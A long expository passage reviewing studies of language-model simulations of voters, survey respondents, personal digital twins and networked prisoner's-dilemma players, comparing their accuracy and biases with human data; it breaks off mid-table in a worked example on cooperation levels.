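Later work distinguishes stability from accuracy. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) describes a study in which Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr repeated a survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves. They compared 21 simulated datasets from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini with three human samples. The simulated results could stay consistent from wave to wave without matching the human results equally well, so a pollster can't take a stable result as a sign of a correct one. The test was shorter than Bisbee and colleagues' three months, and a company may not replace its model within three weeks.

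### How to build and weight a simulated electorate

The simplest method bases simulated voters on people who have already taken a survey. Morris, Leff and Enns (2025), in *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, wrote a persona for each of 1,500 American adults. One persona was a 39-year-old Hispanic man from Florida with some college education, a moderate who leaned Republican, had voted in 2024 and somewhat disapproved of Donald Trump's tariffs.

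This method needs a survey before it can replace one. For their 2026 report, Morris and his colleagues therefore built an electorate from census records, with a system they called THESEUS:

1. They drew 1,000 adult citizens from the American Community Survey, with each person's age, sex, race, education, income and location, and added facts about the local area such as its 2020 vote.
2. Census records do not contain political views. The researchers trained statistical models on about 15,000 earlier interviews and used them to predict each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of the economy and news habits.
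3. They gave GPT-5.4 the whole profile and asked for the probability of each answer to 16 questions. A persona might be 65% likely to approve of Trump, 30% likely to disapprove and 5% likely to be unsure.
4. They weighted the personas to match known totals for the population, then added up the probabilities.

Weighting works as it does in an ordinary poll. If graduates make up 50% of the sample but 40% of adults, each graduate counts as 0.8 of a person and everyone else as 1.2. Pollsters repeat this for race, age and other traits until the sample matches the population on all of them, a procedure called raking. Raking corrects the mix of people but not their answers. If too few of the simulated graduates approve of the president, the sample will understate graduates' approval even with perfect weighting.

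In an optional step, the researchers also asked the model directly what share of the country would choose each answer. They then shifted every persona's probability until the personas' combined estimate lay halfway between its original value and the direct estimate. Each persona's log-odds shift by the same amount, which keeps every probability between 0 and 1. For example, two personas at 80% and 40% average 60%. If the direct estimate is 50%, the target is 55%, and the probabilities become about 76% and 34%. This step helped on difficult questions about recent events. But it mixes what Grief-Albert and colleagues call estimation with emulation, so a more accurate combined estimate is no longer evidence that the simulated people behave like real ones.

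### Two academic simulations and a forecast for 2024

Yu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Simulation on Large Language Models for Decision-Making in Political Science*, show how much a simulated election result can depend on the prompt. They had GPT-4o vote in the 2020 presidential election as synthetic residents of 21 states, using three designs. The errors below are in the Republican share of the two-party vote.

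| What the model received | Average error | Average lean |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic traits | 22.8 points | 22.8 points too Democratic |
| Also the parties' policies and the candidates' backgrounds | 15.0 points | 15.0 points too Democratic |
| Also an ideology, which the model had inferred in an earlier step | 5.2 points | 0.3 points too Republican |

With the two simpler designs, the average error equals the average lean, so the predictions must have missed in the same direction in practically every state. The third design predicted the winner correctly in 19 of the 21 states. Its average lean was close to zero because misses in opposite directions cancelled out. The remaining error of 5.2 points in one candidate's share means an error of more than 10 points in the margin, because the two candidates' shares add up to 100%.

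GPT-4o's training text ran into 2023 and so covered the 2020 result, but the first design still missed by 23 points. This suggests that a model does not automatically use a remembered total when it answers as one voter at a time. The model's lean also varies. When Yu and colleagues filled the demographic prompt with the traits of real ANES respondents from 2016, the simulated vote was 63% Republican, compared with 47.7% among the respondents themselves.

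*FlockVote* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) simulated the 2024 US presidential election with 1,000 voters in each of seven swing states, using an April 2024 version of Alibaba's Qwen-Max. Each persona had eight traits and received a summary of the candidates' positions on the economy, immigration and abortion. Trump won six of the simulated states, and Kamala Harris won Nevada by 0.17 points. In the real election, Trump won all seven.

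That record is weaker evidence than it looks, because opinion in the seven states tends to move together, so they are much less than seven independent tests. Someone who predicted a Trump victory in every state would have scored higher. Zhou and colleagues also report that, without the policy summaries, the Democrats led the simulated vote in Georgia by 22 points before the researchers added religion to the personas and by 16 points afterwards. Polls there in September 2024 had the candidates within half a point of each other. In Pennsylvania, where the polls were also nearly tied, adding religion reduced the simulated Democratic lead from 12 points to 8. The summaries seem to account for most of the remaining correction, so a few paragraphs written by the researchers could decide the simulated winner. The model could not have had access to the election result, but the researchers published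 after the vote, when they knew which settings had matched it.

The night before the vote, Semafor's *An AI polling startup makes its predictions for the 2024 US election* (2024) published a forecast from a company called Aaru. Aaru had built at least a thousand simulated voters in each battleground state from census and other data, given them hundreds of personality traits and fed them news up to the last weekend.

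| State | Aaru's favourite | Probability | Actual winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Trump | 73.3% | Trump |
| North Carolina | Trump | 62.1% | Trump |
| Georgia | Trump | 61.8% | Trump |
| Michigan | Harris | 63.3% | Trump |
| Nevada | Harris | 53.4% | Trump |
| Pennsylvania | Harris | 52.4% | Trump |
| Wisconsin | Harris | 50.9% | Trump |

Semafor summed up Aaru's forecast as a narrow Harris win. The forecast was wrong in four states, but in three of those it had barely favoured her. The Brier score measures the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Aaru's simulated voters scored 0.226, slightly better than always forecasting 50%, but the test was too small to show whether the improvement was due to luck.

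### The 2026 midterms

Verasight ran a stricter test on 14 competitive Senate races, freezing its forecasts five weeks before the election. For each state, it drew 1,000 personas from a table of 21 million combinations of traits, adjusted to match the 2024 election result and newer figures on party identification. OpenAI's GPT-6-sol then estimated the probability of each vote.

| | Simulated voters | Polling averages from the same day |
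|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean | 5.7 points too Republican | 3.8 points too Republican |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The polls did better on all three counts, but not by much. Picking one more winner correctly means almost nothing in 14 races. The typical error is a root-mean-square error, which combines the average lean with the spread of the errors around it. Removing the lean leaves 6.0 points for the simulation and 5.1 for the polls. Most of the simulation's disadvantage was therefore a national error repeated from state to state, and one election year provides only one test of that kind of error.

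Verasight sells surveys of human respondents, so it has an interest in their doing better in this comparison. The company froze its forecasts and documented its method publicly, which limits how much that interest could affect the result, although it also chose the method. Its figures use the returns that *The New York Times* had reported by November 5, two days after the election. Later counts change both errors, but the changes would have to be very uneven across states to alter which error is larger. If every state moved another point towards the Democrats, the errors would be 9.0 and 7.0.

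The House simulation in *Polling Without People* (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026) leaned the other way, giving Democrats a national lead of 18.7 points when the polling average had them ahead by 8.7. Its design was based on psychological research into how people answer surveys. The personas had biographies and memories of important events, and some read news. Each worked through a series of steps before deciding whether to vote and for whom.

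With demographic traits alone, the simulated voters were less Democratic than the polls suggested, and adding biographies and news pushed the estimate far past the polls. Personas who read news leaned more Democratic than those who did not, though with substantial uncertainty. Jonaitis and colleagues say their single weekly wave cannot establish how accurately the method predicts. The simulation would be closer to the actual vote than the polls only if the Democrats' national lead exceeded 13.7 points, the midpoint between the two estimates.

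Researchers often describe language models as leaning left, and the simpler designs for 2020 and 2024 did. Verasight's result leaned Republican, which shows that the data behind the personas can outweigh the model's own lean. Adjusting a simulated electorate to match 2024, a good year for Republicans, may make it slow to register later movement towards the Democrats. Verasight's largest errors were among young voters, independents and people who had not voted in 2024, whose past behaviour is least useful for predicting their next vote. But the polls also leaned Republican, so some of the error probably had another cause, perhaps a change in the final five weeks that neither method could have picked up.

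### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Voting intention is unusually easy for a language model to predict because pollsters ask about it constantly and most of the answer follows from a person's party. Morris and colleagues put 16 questions to THESEUS, and its accuracy fell quickly on other subjects. For each average error, the right-hand column below gives the size of a perfectly random poll that would typically miss by as much. These sizes are upper limits because they assume that half of the population would give each answer.

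| Question | Average error | Equivalent random poll |
|---|---|---|
| Vote for Congress | 1.8 points | 490 people |
| Approval of Trump | 2.1 points | 360 people |
| All 16 questions | 6.6 points | 37 people |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 points | 21 people |
| Deportation policy | 9.2 points | 19 people |
| Voting for a third-party candidate | 10.1 points | 16 people |
| The federal budget | 11.0 points | 13 people |
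| Awareness of recent events in Venezuela | 12.8 points | 10 people |

A real poll becomes more accurate with more respondents, at least until problems such as refusals cause most of the error. THESEUS's average error barely changed, from 6.8 points with 500 personas to 6.7 with 5,000, because asking the same model about more people repeats its mistakes. Its worst result was on Venezuela, which is partly explained by the events there taking place after GPT-5.4's training. But the model also did badly on statehood for Washington, which is an old subject.

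In *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, Morris and Leff invited researchers from other organisations to contribute questions, which makes it less likely that Verasight picked ones the model would fail. They asked 2,000 adults and a matching simulated sample the questions, and the simulated answers failed to match the real ones on both political and non-political subjects. Morris and colleagues report an average error of 14.5 points across 52 questions on subjects including health care, education and technology.

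Newer models and richer personas have not reliably improved accuracy. In its first report, Verasight found the small GPT-4o-mini more accurate than four other OpenAI models, and o3 and GPT-5 later did worse. The 2025 tests by Morris and colleagues compared four combinations of model and prompt on three questions, and a different combination was most accurate on each. The combination that came within a point of the real survey on voting for Congress was the least accurate on approval of Trump. A pollster who chose the prompt that best matched a past election could therefore get a worse estimate on the next opinion question. THESEUS improved most when the model was asked to reason through each persona's politics and background first, which cut the average error from about 8.0 points to 6.7. However, extra reasoning made little difference in SimBench and did not measurably help in the 2025 tests.

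Simulated electorates no longer diverge sharply from real ones in how they vote when the personas include good data on past votes and party. Verasight's 8.3-point error in Senate margins is about four points in each candidate's share, and the polls were not much more accurate. Simulations without such data, like the first designs for 2020 and 2024, still diverge sharply, as do simulated answers to most opinion questions. In Morris and colleagues' first experiment, real and simulated respondents even favored opposite sides, on balance, on whether to limit local zoning rules so that builders could put up more homes. Almost none of the simulated respondents said they didn't know.

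### Groups that differ too much or too little

Pollsters break down their results by party, race, age and education, and the main studies seem to contradict one another on how well simulations reproduce these breakdowns. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested digital twins for the Pew Research Center, a non-profit that runs large surveys. They found that the twins estimated public opinion poorly overall, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. In a companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), they report that the simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. This agrees with Pew's summary of earlier work, in which AI estimates stereotyped groups and understated disagreement.

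In Verasight's Senate test, by contrast, the simulated voters usually got the direction of differences right (a correlation of 0.79 with a large voter survey) but understated their size. THESEUS also understated the differences between parties, with Democrats who were not left-leaning enough and Republicans who were not right-leaning enough. Its average errors were 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans, about twice the error for the whole population.

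Part of the explanation may be how the researchers collected the answers. Verasight asked for probabilities in both of these tests. Yu and colleagues asked each simulated voter for a single choice, and they found exaggerated differences by gender, race and education and too strong a link between ideology and vote. An invented policy question shows how one model could produce both results:

| | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour | Difference |
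|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| Each simulated voter gives the likeliest answer | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| Each simulated voter gives a cautious probability | 60% | 45% | 15 points |

In the middle row, the model correctly identifies the more common answer in each group and gives it every time. This would also make some answers nearly universal, as in Pew's study. In the bottom row, the model identifies the same answers but hedges by moving halfway towards 50%. Drawing each voter's answer at random from accurate probabilities would avoid both errors, but post-trained models' responses tend to concentrate on one answer.

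This account does not explain a result that Morris and colleagues call paradoxical. THESEUS pulled its estimates for the parties towards 50–50 but not its estimates for Black people, young people or graduates, although the model gave probabilities for everyone. The way the researchers added political views could be responsible. Race, age and education came from a real person's census record. Party, ideology and past vote came from separate statistical models, each using that person's demographic traits and location. Among people with the same traits, for example, half might be Republicans who voted for Trump and half Democrats who voted for Harris. If the models draw party and vote independently, half of the simulated Republicans will have voted for Harris. A language model given such a mixed profile could reasonably be expected to answer near the middle. The researchers checked the predicted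 views against national totals and found an error of about 3.6 points, but that check cannot detect mismatches between party and vote, because the totals for each would still be correct.

The subject of the question also matters. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada, on seven subjects from crime to technology. Depending on the subject, the models made differences between groups too small or too large, and they rarely identified which groups differed most. On specific questions, they erased differences in people's access to services and other experiences of daily life, but exaggerated differences by education, sex and race. Two models could also misrepresent the same group in different ways on the same question, so these errors depend partly on the model.

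Ratto's most damaging result is that the models' answers for particular groups were less accurate than using the survey's overall average for every group. This comparison is somewhat unfair, since nobody knows the average without running the survey. But it rules out the possibility that the models' main fault was mildly understating the differences between groups. If two equally large groups are at 55% and 45%, the overall average misses each by 5 points, while a model that predicts 52% and 48% misses each by only 3. To do worse than the average, a model must get the overall level wrong, more than double the real difference, or reverse it. The models were also less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities, which partly matches the result for Black adults in Pew's study. SimBench's losses were largest for groups defined by religion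 and politics.

Campaigns are already interested in simulated focus groups, where they would rely on these differences. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), Yale researcher Claudio Novelli says that models imitate average behaviour well but reproduce outliers badly, and that a party should not use a simulated group to decide something as consequential as an alliance. He sees less risk in using one for internal brainstorming. Researchers could test the competing explanations directly, and with little effort, by giving one model the same personas and questions twice, asking once for single answers and once for probabilities, and comparing both sets of group differences with those of real respondents.

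## Whether knowing more about a person makes an agent act like that person

A persona prompt, such as one for a pollster's simulated voter, usually contains only a few demographic facts like age, sex and party. This may explain many of the failures, since nobody could predict a stranger's answers from those facts alone. If that is the main problem, a digital twin built from hours of someone's own words should act much more like that person.

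*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of this idea. An AI interviewer spoke with each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours, using a script that sociologists had written for another project. The script covered the person's life story, then work, money, health, religion and politics. The researchers created an agent for each person by putting the full transcript into a prompt for GPT-4o and telling it to imitate that person. The people and their agents then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and a Big Five personality questionnaire. They also played five economic games, in which the people could win real money, and took part in five experiments.

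### Scoring a twin against its original

Two weeks later, the participants repeated everything except the interview. On the General Social Survey, they gave the same answers 81% of the time. Park and colleagues therefore divided each twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency and called the result normalized accuracy.

Suppose a woman answers 100 questions and gives the same answer to 80 of them two weeks later. An agent modeled on her matches 68 of her original answers. The agent's normalized accuracy is 68/80, or 85%, which was also the average in the study.

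A twin that scores 85% is therefore right about 69% of the time. Random guessing matches 35% of answers, which gives a score of about 44%. Twins that had only demographic facts scored 71%, and the interview added 14 points.

The score can exceed 100%. A person who gives her usual answer to yes-or-no questions 90% of the time will, if asked twice, give the same answer to 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²). A twin that always gave her usual answer would match 90% of her answers and score 110% (90/82).

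### Attitudes, personality, games and experiments

The 2024 twins scored 85% on attitudes, and their normalized correlations were 0.80 on personality and 0.66 on the economic games. The twins and the people showed an effect in the same four of the five experiments.

In November 2026, Park and colleagues revised the study under a new title, replacing GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5. They dropped 27 survey questions because the interview had asked nearly the same thing. They also built twins from both interviews and survey answers, leaving out the answers each twin had to predict.

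| Measure | Twin with demographic facts | Twin with interview | Twin with interview and survey | Same people two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes: answers matched | 60.4% | 69.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Personality: correlation with the person's five trait scores | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Games: average error on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Games: correlation across people within each game | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
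| Experiments: typical size of effect, relative to people's | 8.2 times | 5.2 times | 4.9 times | – |

The revision reports raw scores first, which avoids a flaw in the normalized scores. A normalized score averages a separate ratio for each person, and someone whose two sets of answers barely agree can contribute a huge ratio. On personality, the twins with interviews and surveys had a normalized correlation of 1.00, although their raw correlation was 0.86 and the correlation between people's own two sets of answers was 0.95.

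Personal information clearly helped the twins match people's attitudes and personality, but not their choices in the games. No twin had a meaningfully lower error than the 0.28 that would come from predicting the average choice for everyone. The earlier score of 66% was misleading because it compared each person's five choices with the twin's five choices. Most people send more in one game than they give in another, so a twin that reproduces this common pattern gets a high correlation without any information about the individual. When the researchers compared people within a single game, the correlations almost vanished. In the dictator game, people's gifts had a correlation of 0.13 with their interview twins' gifts, compared with 0.45 with their own gifts on a second attempt.

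The twins greatly exaggerated the effects in the experiments. For the four experiments with a clear human effect, a researcher who planned studies from the interview twins' results would recruit between 3 and 20 people per condition, but detecting the effects in people required between 21 and 145. The 2024 version reported a correlation of 0.98 between the twins' effects and people's, but an error in the analysis had inflated it. The corrected figure is 0.68, and with Claude Opus 5.5 it is 0.91. Five experiments are too few to make any of these correlations reliable.

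More of the same kind of information adds little accuracy. Twins given a random 20% of each interview matched 67.1% of attitudes, compared with 69.4% for twins given the full transcript. Switching from GPT-4o to GPT-6.1 Sol made a larger difference, raising accuracy by 5 points on 50 of the participants with the same transcripts and prompt.

Park and two of his co-authors designed the study and collected the data before they founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, but they revised the paper afterwards.

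### Twins on unfamiliar questions

Twin-2K-500, a public dataset from Toubia and colleagues, lets researchers build digital twins of more than 2,000 Americans from their answers to over 500 questions covering personality, reasoning ability, economic preferences and psychological biases. In the first test, the twins matched people's answers 88% as consistently as people matched their own when asked again, but they reproduced only about half of the experimental effects.

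For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui, Toubia and colleagues (2025) invited the same people back for 19 new preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, including willingness to share a news article, interest in a job and attitudes to hiring by algorithm. The twins ran on GPT-4.1 and answered the same questions as the people they were modelled on.

The researchers defined accuracy as one minus the average distance between the person's answer and the twin's, divided by the range of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 0.83. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation across people, which measures whether people who gave higher answers had twins who gave higher answers too.

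| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Giving the model more than 500 of a person's answers improved accuracy by only 0.014 over giving it no information about the person, and the improvement over giving it demographic facts was not significant. The answers helped the correlation more, but it was still low, at 0.20. Other models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, gave similar results. Centaur, which Binz and colleagues trained on human choices, did worse than GPT-4.1.

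A further test suggests that much of the difficulty lies in the questions, whose answers are hard to predict from the personal data. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional machine-learning model separately on each outcome, using the same personal data and up to 650 people's real answers to the question. The correlation between its predictions and the real answers stayed below 0.29. The twins, which had seen no answers to the question, did as well as this model trained on about 180 people. So the twins made fairly good use of the personal data. Asking people another 500 questions of the same kind would probably not help much.

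### How 85% and 0.20 can both be true

The two headline figures measure different things. In an invented example, 800 of 1,000 people answer yes to a yes-or-no question. Two weeks later, 875 of the 1,000 give the same answer. Their twins also give 800 yeses and 200 noes, but only 72 of the 200 twins that say no belong to people who said no.

| Who answers | Matches with people's first answers | Normalized accuracy | Correlation |
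|---|---|---|---|
| The same people, two weeks later | 875 | 100% | 0.61 |
| Their twins | 744 | 85% | 0.20 |
| A model that always says yes | 800 | 91% | none |

The twins are 85% as accurate as the people themselves, but always giving the most common answer would score higher, and the twins are poor at predicting who disagrees with the majority.

Real data show a similar pattern. Toubia and colleagues' figures imply that people repeated their own answers with about 82% accuracy. If the same were true of Peng and colleagues' questions, the normalized accuracy would be 91% for the twins and 90% for the model with no personal information.

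Accuracy can also stay the same while the correlation improves. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. Twins given only demographic facts both answer 3, so each is wrong by one point. Twins given the full data answer 3 and 5. Each is still wrong by one point, but they now put the two people in the right order.

The choice of measure does not explain the whole difference. Park and colleagues also calculated correlations across people for their interview twins, and found 0.57 for attitude questions with ordered answers and 0.65 for yes-or-no ones. Their method corrects for coarse answer scales, which raises the figures, but probably not enough to account for the gap from 0.20. The subject matter must also make a difference. The interviews contain the answers to about one in ten of the attitude questions and some basis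 for inferring another four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. In contrast, few of Peng and colleagues' participants are likely to have revealed in a personality test whether they would share a particular article.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues name five ways their twins differed from people. Park and colleagues later checked for similar faults in their own twins, mostly on attitude questions.

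| Distortion | Peng and colleagues' twins | Park and colleagues' twins with interview and survey |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient individuation: twins stay too close to the model's default answers | Average distance of 0.175 from the model with no personal information, and 0.252 from the real person | Matched the person on 73% of answers and the uninformed model on 64% |
| Stereotyping: twins rely too much on demographics | Closest of all to twins with demographic facts alone (0.132) | Closer to the person than to the demographic prediction, by 3.6 points |
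| Representation bias: twins are more accurate for some groups | Better for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance | Gap by education fell from 6.9 points to 2.7, while the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 |
| Ideological bias: twins favour certain views | More trusting of other people, and also of technology | Almost no lean to left or right, even with demographic facts alone |
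| Hyper-rationality: twins are better informed and more logical than people | Near-perfect knowledge and fewer reasoning errors | No improvement in the economic games |

The first row needs careful reading because a forecaster who can explain only a little of how people differ should keep every forecast close to the average. With a correlation of 0.29, the forecasts with the smallest squared errors would vary only 29% as much as people's answers. So answers close to the average don't prove that a model ignored the personal data, but they still make the twins a poor silicon sample.

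The two ideological tests are hard to compare because Park and colleagues looked for a shift towards liberal or conservative answers, while Peng and colleagues found differences that don't fit that division. Their twins were more willing than people to accept algorithms in hiring and to pay taxes for health care, and were less bothered by targeted advertising.

Of the distortions, personal data corrected hyper-rationality the least. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026), twins from six models reproduced between 5 and 11 of 16 psychological effects that Toubia and colleagues' participants had shown. One task tests whether an arbitrary number influences people's estimates of how many countries there are in Africa. Twins that ran on Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct answer, 54, in 99.95% of cases, so the arbitrary number could have almost no influence. Twins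 from five of the models refused a vaccine in a hypothetical scenario less than 10% of the time, while about 45% of people typically refuse it.

Memory can produce the opposite error. People often stick with the option already selected for them. Peng and colleagues' twins showed this default effect strongly in a classic experiment but not in a new one.

In the trust game, Park and colleagues' twins given both interviews and surveys sent 52% of their money, while people sent 68%. In the public goods game, the twins paid 56% into the common pot, while people paid in 74%. The researchers suggest that an interview may reveal what people value without showing how they act when money or reputation is at stake. Fine-tuning an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on the participants' own data raised accuracy on attitudes to 75.2%, but in the games the model made the same choices for nearly everyone and sent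 and contributed 90%, far more than people did.

### Whether a twin's questionnaire measures the same traits

A psychologist who gives someone a personality test is usually interested in the traits behind the answers. The test works only if the questions relate to those traits as the psychologist expects. Zhang and Ma examined whether this holds for twins, using a standard check called measurement invariance, which has two levels here:

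1. Configural invariance means that the questions fall into the same groups. "I worry a lot" should belong with other questions about neuroticism, for example.
2. Metric invariance means that each question is also equally closely tied to its group. If "I worry a lot" is a weak sign of neuroticism in people but a very strong one in twins, the same total score means different things for each.

Twins that ran on Gemma 4 passed the first check, because their answers put the questions into the expected five groups however much information the twins had. Twins that ran on other models passed it in only some conditions. None of the comparisons between twins and people passed the second check. For more than half of the questions, the link between the answers and the trait being measured differed significantly between twins and people. The link was often stronger in the twins, whose answers followed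 the textbook structure of personality more closely than people's did.

Richer information made the twins more like people in other respects, including how personality scores related to other measures. A selection of information related to the Big Five worked nearly as well as everything available, which suggests that relevance mattered more than quantity. Zhang and Ma also used human data to make a simple correction for each question. This removed most of the difference in average trait scores between twins and people, but had little effect on how well the twins predicted which people would give high or low answers.

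These results limit how researchers can use a twin's score. Comparing the average neuroticism of twins and people would be unreliable even if the two averages agreed, because the questions do not measure quite the same thing in both. In a second dataset, however, the human answers did not divide cleanly into the five expected traits either, so the models are not the only source of the problem.

### Imitating one man to his friends

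Questionnaires leave out how a person talks. In November 2026, Wellyanto and colleagues introduced the Personal Imitation Game, in which a model has to pass as a particular person rather than as any human being, as in the standard Turing test. An interrogator chats with two players, one whom the interrogator knows well and one who is imitating that person. They spend up to ten minutes on a set problem, such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper.

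The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro to build a twin of one of themselves. It could draw on a personality test, notes on his writing style, a 2,400-word autobiography and an archive of 434,085 messages from a decade of conversations. Before each reply, the software retrieved the 50 passages from the archive that best matched the conversation.

Twenty of his friends took part without knowing that one player was an AI. In ten rounds, the interrogator chose between the twin and a friend imitating the man, and seven picked the twin. In another 20 rounds, the interrogator chose between the twin and the man himself, and 13 chose correctly. Neither result differs significantly from chance. The true rate of correct choices in the second test could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 82%, so the twin might have been indistinguishable from the man or quite easy to detect. The man was also at a disadvantage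 because he was playing two games at once.

The game may reveal little about the twin because it is too hard for the interrogators. When only people played, interrogators picked out their real friend in 17 of 30 rounds, which is also no better than chance. The rules discouraged personal questions that would have identified the friend, and shared history is unlikely to come up in a conversation about an elephant. Wellyanto and colleagues describe two related tests with judges who knew the person. In the Individual Turing Test, current methods failed with acquaintances but did much better with strangers. In IMPersona, the best system, which combined fine-tuning with an organised memory of past messages, reached a pass rate of 44.4%.

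The friends' comments suggest that the twin had learned the man's style but overdid it. They noticed too many emojis, the same greeting three times in one format, and a favourite phrase that came too early in the conversation. One interrogator called the player incompetent and became suspicious when it did not object, because his friend would have. The prompt may be partly responsible, since it told the model to stay on topic.

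The twin also made little use of the facts it had, even relevant ones in the message archive. In one round, the interrogator recognised the real man because he mentioned New Orleans, where the two had been to a bachelor party. The twin saw the same exchange but made no use of it.

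## What changes when agents respond to one another over many rounds

A survey answer or a gift in the dictator game is a single decision. In many social situations, people act, see what others did and act again. To simulate this, agents need to react realistically as well as choose realistically, and an error in one round changes what the other agents see in the next. Interaction could therefore make a task harder for simulated participants, but it could also hide their individual errors if these cancel out in a large group.

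### A dilemma played on a network

Researchers often use the prisoner's dilemma to study repeated interaction. The payoffs below come from an experiment in Spain, where players earned points they could exchange for money.

| Your choice | Neighbour cooperates | Neighbour defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 7 | 0 |
| Defect | 10 | 0 |

A player never earns less by defecting than by cooperating, and earns three points more if the neighbour cooperates. A player who cares only about the current round therefore has no reason to cooperate. But two players earn 7 points each if they both cooperate and nothing if they both defect. Repeated rounds give even a selfish player a reason to cooperate, because the neighbour may cooperate in return.

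Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, had 1,229 people play the Prisoner's Dilemma on two computer networks. The players were final-year students from 42 high schools, according to *Gender Differences in Cooperation*. Each student had four neighbours on one network, a regular lattice, and between 2 and 16 on the other. Students made one choice per round, which applied to all their neighbours, and then saw what each neighbour had chosen and earned. They played 51 rounds with fixed neighbours and 59 in which the software shuffled the neighbours every round.

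The students behaved almost identically on both networks, although many theorists had predicted more cooperation on the uneven one. With fixed neighbours, cooperation fell quickly from about 60% to 40%, then slowly to about 30%. Some students almost never cooperated and a few nearly always did.

The students showed what the researchers call "moody" conditional cooperation. Students who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if many of their neighbours had also cooperated. Those who had just defected were no more likely to cooperate in that case and, if anything, took advantage of cooperative neighbours. The neighbours' earnings made no difference.

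### Llama 4 in the students' place

In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with language models, using the same networks, payoffs and sequence of shuffles. They called the two choices green and brown so that the models would be less likely to recognise the game. They also told each agent that its neighbours were human, which changed the agents' behaviour substantially.

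Nine open models cooperated at very different rates on the lattice. The researchers continued with a version of Meta's Llama 4 because its overall cooperation rate was closest to the students'. Its match with the students on the fixed lattice therefore partly reflects that choice, and the other three versions of the experiment are fairer tests.

| Network | Students' average cooperation | Llama 4's average | Students' standard deviation | Llama 4's standard deviation |
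|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed neighbours | 36.8% | 29.1% | 17.0 points | 6.9 points |
| Uneven, fixed neighbours | 40.5% | 31.4% | 15.8 points | 14.8 points |
| Lattice, shuffled neighbours | 29.2% | 23.8% | 20.9 points | 4.7 points |
| Uneven, shuffled neighbours | 32.2% | 36.1% | 20.9 points | 8.9 points |

Llama 4 matched the students' group-level behaviour fairly well. Its averages differed from theirs by 4 to 9 points, and its cooperation also fell early and then levelled off. With fixed neighbours, the shape of the network made little difference to either. Llama 4 reproduced the effect of shuffling neighbours less accurately. Shuffling lowered the students' cooperation by about 8 points on both networks, but it lowered Llama 4's by 5 points on the lattice and raised it by 5 on the uneven network. Some of the students' drop may have come from experience, since the same students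 played both versions one after the other.

The individual agents were much less realistic. If every agent on the fixed lattice had cooperated with the same 29.1% probability in each of the 51 rounds, their cooperation rates would have had a standard deviation of 6.4 points by chance alone. The actual figure was 6.9, so the 625 agents varied hardly more than identical agents would have. This is not surprising, because every agent was the same model with nearly the same prompt, while the students had lasting differences in how trusting or selfish they were. Giving the agents different temperatures, or describing them as students or as men and women, made little difference. Qwen3 32B showed the same lack of variety.

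Llama 4's spread was close to the students' on the uneven network with fixed neighbours. That may be because an agent with two neighbours receives a very different prompt from one with 16. But the number of neighbours had no clear effect on cooperation among the students, so the simulation may have matched their spread for the wrong reason.

The agents also responded to their neighbours differently from the students. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues compared how likely students and agents were to cooperate after seeing a given share of their neighbours do so. For agents that had just cooperated, the typical error ranged from 22 to 40 percentage points across the four versions. For those that had just defected, it ranged from 5 to 24 points, and on the fixed lattice the relation between their neighbours' cooperation and their own ran in the opposite direction from the students'. In many cases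 the agents reacted more sharply than the students.

The researchers then replaced a fifth of the agents with random ones that cooperated half the time, because some students seemed to have played without any strategy. This brought the ups and downs of cooperation on the fixed networks closer to the human data. Errors in reactions after cooperating also shrank but remained large, at 25 points on the fixed lattice. Adding random agents can therefore make a population look more varied without making any agent respond as a person would.

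### How wrong individuals can produce a right total

An invented example shows how the group can come out right when the individuals are wrong. Suppose that each player's chance of cooperating is a fixed amount, a, plus some fraction, b, of the share of neighbours who cooperated in the last round. Cooperation settles at the level c that reproduces itself:

c = a + bc, so c = a / (1 − b)

Many combinations of a and b give the same level. The three populations below all settle at 30%. The last column gives the new level after a reward raises everyone's chance of cooperating by five percentage points.

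| Population | Chance of cooperating | Settles at | With the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores neighbours | 30% | 30% | 35% |
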